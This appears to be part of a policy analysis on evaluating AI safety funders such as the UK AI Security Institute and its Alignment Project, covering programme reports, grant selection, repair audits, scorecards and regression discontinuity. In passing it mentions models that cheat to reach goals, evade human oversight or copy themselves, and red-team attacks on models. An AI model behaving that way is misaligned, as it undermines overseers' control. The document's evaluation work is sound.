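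AISI has shown that it can say unwelcome things in public, which counts against the idea that its ties to companies have silenced it. In November 2026 its two directors sent the prime minister a letter about the risks of AI. The letter said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A critical report on a single partner's product would be a stronger test, because a warning about the whole industry gives no company a particular reason to end its cooperation.

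A count of ties could separate useful ones from merely friendly ones by recording their terms and results. Suppose laboratory X has access agreements with five companies, each of which may block publication of the findings. It has tested five models, but no company has changed anything. Laboratory Y has only two agreements, but it can publish after giving the company 30 days to fix a fault, and its tests have led to three stronger safeguards. Counting ties alone would rank X above Y, even though Y has better publication terms and has done more for safety.

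It may be hard to prove that Y's tests caused those changes, but an evaluator can check the terms of an agreement on the day it is signed. She can ask who may block publication, how much notice a company must give before ending access, and whether the public body could still test the next model after publishing something the company disliked.

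## Programme reports: what safety funders publish about their own results

Funders know things about their programmes that papers, payrolls and contracts don't record, such as which faults their staff reported to companies, and they publish some of this in programme reports. These reports are convenient for evaluators, but the people who write them usually want the programme to continue, which gives them a reason to present its results favourably.

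### What AISI says it achieved

The AI Security Institute's earliest reports were mostly about hiring. It published four progress reports between September 2023 and May 2024. The first covered 11 weeks and announced an advisory board, new professors and four research partnerships. These are all inputs, which is reasonable for an organisation that had only just started work.

By its first anniversary it had more to report. Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, listed these outputs:

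- evaluations of 16 models
- the interim edition of an international scientific report on AI safety
- dozens of ready-made tests for use with Inspect

They also described some early outcomes. Other governments and some leading developers were using Inspect, and 16 companies had promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their systems. At a summit in Seoul, 28 international partners had agreed that advanced models should not have certain dangerous abilities without safeguards. But these promises are weak outcomes until somebody acts differently because of them. The UK obtained them through diplomacy, so AISI's contribution is hard to separate from that of ministers and other governments.

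The next review, *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), listed ten achievements without dividing them into inputs, outputs and outcomes, but most are easy to classify.

| Claim | Kind |
|---|---|
| Published the first Frontier AI Trends Report | Output |
| Tested more than 30 models and published a large study of AI persuasion | Output |
| Developed better methods for evaluating models | Output |
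| Found vulnerabilities and helped to fix them | Output (finding), outcome (fixing) |
| Released tools that governments, companies and academics use | Output (tools), outcome (use) |
| Launched or expanded funding programmes | Input to other people's research |
| Ran exercises and briefings for government | Output |
| Helped to develop an international network on AI measurement | Input (relational capital) |
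| Agreed closer collaboration with AI companies | Input (relational capital) |
| Improved its own strategy, culture and leadership | Input |

Only two of the ten claims include an outcome. Beaumont also says the exercises ensure that the UK will not be caught off guard, which would be an important outcome, but his evidence is that the exercises took place. A better test would be whether officials responded faster or made fewer mistakes in a later exercise.

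Some of the numbers are less informative than they look. Beaumont says AISI tested more models than ever in 2025, but "more than 30" appears to be the total since it began. Subtracting the 16 models from the first year leaves more than 14, so the pace may hardly have changed. Testing one model thoroughly can also be more useful than testing five quickly.

Beaumont also says that a project with the security company Grey Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports about 62,000 harmful behaviours from 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. The figure is therefore probably a count of successful attacks, about 3% of attempts. Many of these may have exploited the same weakness, so there may be far fewer than 62,000 separate faults to fix.

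Neither review describes a project that failed or a test that turned out to be wrong. An organisation doing difficult research for two years must have had some of both. Publishing them would help other testers avoid the same mistakes and make the successes easier to believe.

Favourable comments from outsiders don't necessarily add new evidence. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls AISI "highly effective" and says it has identified dozens of vulnerabilities. The article's source for the vulnerabilities is the annual report of DSIT, the department that ran AISI at the time, so an evaluator who counted both documents would count that claim twice.

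In its annual report, DSIT (2026) said AISI had secured access agreements with the major developers. Two months later, the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, but AISI has no legal power to require it. A count of signed agreements might not have shown this interruption.

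The annual report also lists the indicators DSIT uses to track its progress. Under "technology you can trust", the outcome that includes AISI, the only indicator is the percentage of adults who say they recently came across potentially harmful content or behaviour online. AISI could prevent a serious cyberattack without changing that percentage. The indicators for economic growth include field-weighted citation impact, a form of field-normalised citations, for British science in general. None of the headline indicators is designed to measure AI safety.

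### The Alignment Project's first round

The Alignment Project, the international fund that AISI leads, has published more about how it chose its grants than about what they achieved, partly because the grants are new. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, published in February 2026, reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7.5% of the applications.

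These numbers measure demand for the money rather than the quality of the research. Selection narrowed the range of countries considerably. The 60 projects came from eight countries, according to the government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

AISI put the money available at £27 million, slightly less than the £30 million that Resolution gives for the fund. An equal split of £27 million would give each project £450,000, but the actual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Some applicants could also receive computing power and expert advice, which a comparison of cash grants would not include.

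AISI's *How to apply* sets out five criteria for choosing projects:

- relevance to the fund's aims
- feasibility
- innovation
- actionability, meaning a clear route to practical use
- the team's ability to deliver, including a sensible budget

A project could meet all five of these criteria for a promising proposal and still find nothing useful. AISI judges results against goals agreed with each team. Teams submit milestone reports, usually monthly, to be paid, and a final report on their findings, deliverables and overall impact. The Alignment Project team then checks whether they have achieved "all agreed outcomes".

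This arrangement gives teams a reason to finish what they promised, but it could discourage them from abandoning a bad idea. The people who check the final reports also work for the programme, and the reports will help to establish its success. AISI used a separate panel to assess full applications, so that staff who had helped applicants improve their proposals would not also judge them. It could also use a separate panel to check the final reports.

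One of the funded projects shows why the wording of the agreed goals matters. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. They want to make the results of training more predictable, and eventually easier to steer towards safe behaviour. AISI says they will also test whether a technical change can speed up training and improve performance. If the change sped up training without making it easier to steer, the project would succeed as capability work but fail as safety work, and a final report that gave it one overall mark could hide the difference.

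In February, both AISI and the press release promised a second round for the summer. The fund's website, AISI's *The Alignment Project*, now says that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. The website also says that the first round awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects, whereas the February announcement said that £27 million was available and put the number of projects at exactly 60. The difference is small, but an evaluator would need a list of payments to know how much researchers have received.

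### The Canadian partner programme

Canada supports part of the Alignment Project through its own safety institute. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs the institute's research programme, which funded four researchers. Two work at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, and two at the Vector Institute in Toronto. Amii (2026) reports that its two researchers will each receive $165,000 for a year, with an option to extend for another year.

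At Amii, Linglong Kong is studying whether further training while a model is in use can correct bad behaviour it has learned, such as cheating to reach a goal. Bei Jiang is looking for better ways to estimate failures so rare that ordinary tests miss them.

Several funders could claim credit if Jiang's method prevented a serious failure, so anyone adding up the results of national programmes should count each project only once. Jiang could also report how well her method predicts later failures, which would be more informative than another announcement of the grant.

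### How an American AI institute presented its record

NSF's National AI Research Institutes have a stronger reason to report countable results, because they have to compete for renewal. One of them, Georgia Tech-led AI4OPT, works on optimisation (the mathematics of finding the best available choice) for problems such as running power grids and supply chains. It is therefore not a safety programme, though its new phase includes research on responsible AI.

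According to Granted's *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026), AI4OPT reported more than 250 publications, 12 technology transfers and new public datasets from its first phase. NSF renewed the institute for another five years with $20 million. Granted sells software for writing grant applications, and these counts are second-hand, so an evaluator should check them against the institute's own reports to NSF.

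The 12 technology transfers are closer to practical use than the publications, but a "technology transfer" might be anything from a power company running an institute's software every day to a licence that nobody ever used. A list of who received what, and whether they still use it, would make the count much more informative.

The physics institute IAIFI, which NSF also renewed, emphasised training and careers. Its record included eight postdoctoral fellows, three of whom had become faculty members, and 20 doctorates since 2021. NSF did not renew a third institute, AI2ES, whose work on trustworthy AI for weather forecasting is probably the closest of the three to safety research.

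Granted concludes that countable records helped distinguish the two surviving institutes from AI2ES, but its article gives no counts for AI2ES, so readers can't tell whether that institute had fewer publications or trainees. In its public statement, NSF praised the institutes' work and said that further awards depended on appropriations, so available funding may also have affected the outcome. Three institutes without comparable figures are too little evidence to show which results NSF rewarded.

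According to Granted, NSF can give an institute's annual evaluation reports to the outside reviewers who advise on renewal. Reviewers then have years of evidence instead of one polished application, but staff also know from the first year that their figures may decide whether they keep their jobs, which is the situation Goodhart's law describes. A safety institute facing the same competition would be wise to count publications even if it thought they were a poor measure of its work.

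### The independent evaluation that has not appeared

In its first evaluation strategy, Britain's science department (DSIT, 2025) says that good comparison groups are hard to find, benefits can take decades, and results often build on work funded from other sources. It expects evaluations to cost about 1% to 10% of a programme's budget, with a smaller share for expensive programmes. It also promises to put every evaluation on a government register and publish reports promptly.

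New programmes above £40 million must have a steering group to improve outside scrutiny. The Alignment Project, at £27 million, is too small to require one. Evaluations usually cost 1% to 10% of a programme's budget, which would be £270,000 to £2.7 million for this fund.

The strategy names AISI as an example. DSIT had commissioned an evaluation of AISI's first two years, with findings due by early 2026. It was to combine a process evaluation, which assesses how well an organisation works, with an impact evaluation, which assesses what it changed. It would examine how AISI had matured and its early effects on research, international agreement and the wider field.

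Ipsos, a research company, won the contract, which was worth £374,531.79 and had an end date of 31 March 2026 (DSIT, 2024). Ipsos had to first propose several designs with their costs, then carry out one of them. The contract's value is about 0.6% of the £66 million planned for AISI in 2025/26. This is slightly below DSIT's normal range, although that range allows for large programmes and this was only an initial study.

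No report from this evaluation appears to be public as of November 2026, nor does any independent evaluation of another publicly funded AI safety programme. Ipsos may have finished its work and given it to officials. The government might have good reasons to withhold parts of it, but it could still publish the methods, the number of people interviewed and the findings on how AISI is run.

According to a UKRI notice (2025), Frontier Economics has a contract of about £499,000 to evaluate AI investments by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council between 2013 and 2029. The evaluation could provide useful methods and comparison data, but safety projects are only part of what the council funds, so readers would learn little about them from an average for its whole portfolio.

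### Checking that a fault was fixed

The best evidence in AISI's reports concerns specific changes to AI systems. Xander Davies leads a team that attacks models to find their weaknesses. He said in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that after his team reports a problem, companies "try to fix it" and send something back. If that happens regularly, AISI is changing products that many people use.

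An evaluator could check such a claim by repeating the attack. Suppose a prompt makes a model give hacking instructions in 80 out of 100 attempts before the company's repair and in 2 out of 100 afterwards. The evaluator should also try new versions of the prompt. If those still work in 70 out of 100 attempts, the model still has the weakness and the repair only blocked the original wording.

She would also need to know whether AISI caused the repair. A dated report to the company, followed by a software change, would support the claim that it did. But if the company's records showed that its staff had already found the fault, AISI's report may only have sped up the repair. Fixing the fault even a few weeks sooner could still matter if criminals were about to find it.

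AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to defeat the safeguards of two models released six months apart. That effort measures how well a product resists attack, which is much closer to an outcome than the number of models tested. But the difference doesn't show who deserves the credit, since company engineers may have improved the safeguards for their own reasons.

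Some findings are kept secret because publishing an unfixed fault could help attackers, which makes all this harder for outsiders to check. Raconteur found only two detailed evaluations of named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though AISI has since published more.

AISI could let an independent auditor with security clearance check a random sample of the repairs it claims to have made. Suppose it claims 50 repairs and the auditor checks ten. If 20 of the 50 claims were false, the chance that all ten in her sample would be true is about 0.3%. If five were false, the chance would be about 31%. The audit would therefore be good at detecting widespread exaggeration, but could easily miss a few false claims. The auditor could publish how many claims she checked and how many were true without revealing any of the faults.

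### Checking that someone used a test or a finding

A developer's use of a safety test is easier to see. For example, AISI has built a benchmark for early signs that a model can copy itself. A company that used it might name the test and give the result in the safety report it publishes with a new model. An evaluator could then ask which version the company ran and, if she had access, run it again.

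She should also ask what the company would have done if the model had failed. A rule written before the test, such as one that delays release above a certain score, would be good evidence that the test could affect a decision. If nobody can describe a result that would have changed the company's plans, the company used the test but may not have become more careful.

AISI may have good reason to keep the test questions private, because developers could train a model to answer them without making it safer. AISI could still publish the test's name and version, and let the auditor confirm that the company ran the test correctly.

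When a government uses a finding in a rule, the rule is usually public. The evaluator could compare drafts from before and after officials received the finding, look for a reference to it, and ask the people who wrote the rule what they would have done without it. The interviews matter because officials sometimes cite research to support a decision they have already made.

The Seoul agreement mentioned chemical and biological weapons and models that evade human oversight, both of which AISI studies. But many people were already worried about these subjects, so the overlap is weak evidence that AISI's findings shaped the text. An official's notes showing that a particular test changed the wording would be much stronger evidence. Such notes may stay confidential for years, especially if the finding reached ministers through a security briefing.

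### Two grants, two scorecards

If funders combine these kinds of evidence into one number, the result can depend almost entirely on which measures they choose.

Suppose grant A leads to 200 citations, one patent, two company partners and jobs for three trainees, only one of whom still works in safety. Grant B leads to 12 citations, no patent, no partner and two trainees who both still work in safety. But B's researchers discover that a safety test has been passing dangerous models, and the organisation that runs the test withdraws it.

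To put the measures on the same scale, the funder scores the better grant on each measure as 1 and the other as a proportional fraction. A has 200 citations and B has 12, so B scores 12 ÷ 200 = 0.06.

| Measure | Grant A | Grant B | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 200 | 12 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Patents | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trainees placed | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Company partners | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
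| Changed practice | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.80 | 0.35 |

With equal weights, A scores much higher than B. If the funder instead uses only two measures, changed practice and the number of trainees still in safety work, B scores higher. A has one trainee still in safety work to B's two, so it scores 0.5 for retention and 0 for changed practice, an average of 0.25. B scores 1 on both, so its average is four times A's.

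Neither scorecard is neutral. The first uses equal weights, so one patent counts as much as removing a test that gave developers false confidence. If the other four measures shared the remaining weight equally, changed practice would need about 45% of the total for B to match A. The second ignores citations, although some of A's 200 might come from researchers who used its results to make a system safer.

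Another problem with scaling each measure to the best grant is that research neither team worked on can shrink the gap between A and B. If the funder added a third grant with 2,000 citations and nothing else, A's citation score would drop from 1 to 0.1, and its average on the first scorecard would fall from 0.80 to 0.62, while B's would fall only from 0.35 to 0.33. Fixed standards, such as a set number of citations for a full point, would avoid this.

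DSIT has used a different approach for several international research funds. Evaluators set standards for good performance in advance, then judge numerical and descriptive evidence against them. For a safety grant, the top standard might require a developer to confirm that it changed a system because of the research. Grant B could meet a similar standard if the organisation that withdrew the test confirmed that the research was the reason.

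This requires more judgement than averaging five numbers. Two evaluators might disagree about how serious the faulty test was, but they would at least be arguing about the test itself. A funder that still wants a single score should choose the weights before seeing the results, and publish the separate figures so that others can try different weights.

### Comparing applicants near the funding line

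Verifying a result does not show whether it would have happened without the funding. Evaluators can estimate this by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line, a method called regression discontinuity. The UK Space Agency has listed this method among those it wants its evaluators to know.

Suppose reviewers score proposals out of 100 and fund every team that gets at least 70. A team with 71 is probably much like a team with 69. If teams just above the cutoff later do much better than teams just below it, the grant is a likely reason. Comparing all winners with all losers would be less fair, since a team with 95 would probably have done better than a team with 30 even without the grant.

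Scores may still predict success near the line, so evaluators usually allow for this. A simple version of the model is:

later result = *a* + *b* × (score − 70) + *c* × funded + chance

"Funded" is 1 for teams that won a grant and 0 for the others. The number *b* is how much results usually improve with each extra point, and *c* is the jump at the line. Suppose the result being measured is whether a team is still doing safety research two years later. If the trend among rejected teams reaches 40% at a score of 70, and the trend among funded teams starts at 60%, the estimated effect of the grant is 20 percentage points. The estimate applies only to teams near the line, and the best applicants might have needed the money less.

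The Alignment Project funded 60 teams and rejected 41 shortlisted teams. Perhaps 15 in each group would have been close calls. If nine of those 15 funded teams and six of those 15 rejected teams stayed in safety research, the difference would be 20 percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval would run from about −15 to +55 points, which is compatible with a small harmful effect, no effect or a very large benefit.

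A simple comparison would need about 95 teams on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 percentage points. With 15 teams per side in each round, that would take six or seven rounds, and AISI doesn't expect to run another round like this one in 2026. Rarer outcomes would need even more teams. If grants doubled the chance of changing a company's practice from 5% to 10%, the comparison would need more than 400 teams on each side.

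Using all 101 shortlisted teams would narrow the interval to about 20 points either way, but it would again compare the strongest proposals with the weakest. DSIT acknowledges in its strategy that research programmes often have too few awards for this kind of method. Its analysts, who are trying to build comparison groups for space grants from other data, also list small samples among their difficulties.

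A further complication is that the Alignment Project may not have had a single funding cutoff. Each funder could score applications by its own criteria, so a team just below one funder's cutoff might have been well above another's. The evaluator would need all the funders' scores, and splitting the teams by funder would make the groups even smaller.

The rejected teams also received some help. AISI planned for every shortlisted applicant to spend four weeks improving the proposal with an expert. If that advice was useful, comparing funded and rejected teams on the shortlist would measure only what the grant added to the advice.

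Comparing teams just above and just below the shortlist cutoff would include more teams, at least on the lower side, since roughly 700 applications did not make the shortlist. But not every shortlisted team won a grant. If 40% of the teams just above the cutoff won one, and all the teams just above it, taken together, later did 6 points better than those just below, the implied effect of a grant would be 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 points. This assumes that the four weeks of expert help had no separate effect.

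AISI could still prepare for a better comparison by keeping every reviewer's scores and combining several rounds of grants. Before announcing the winners, it should ask applicants for permission to contact them later, because a rejected team has little reason to fill in a survey two years afterwards.
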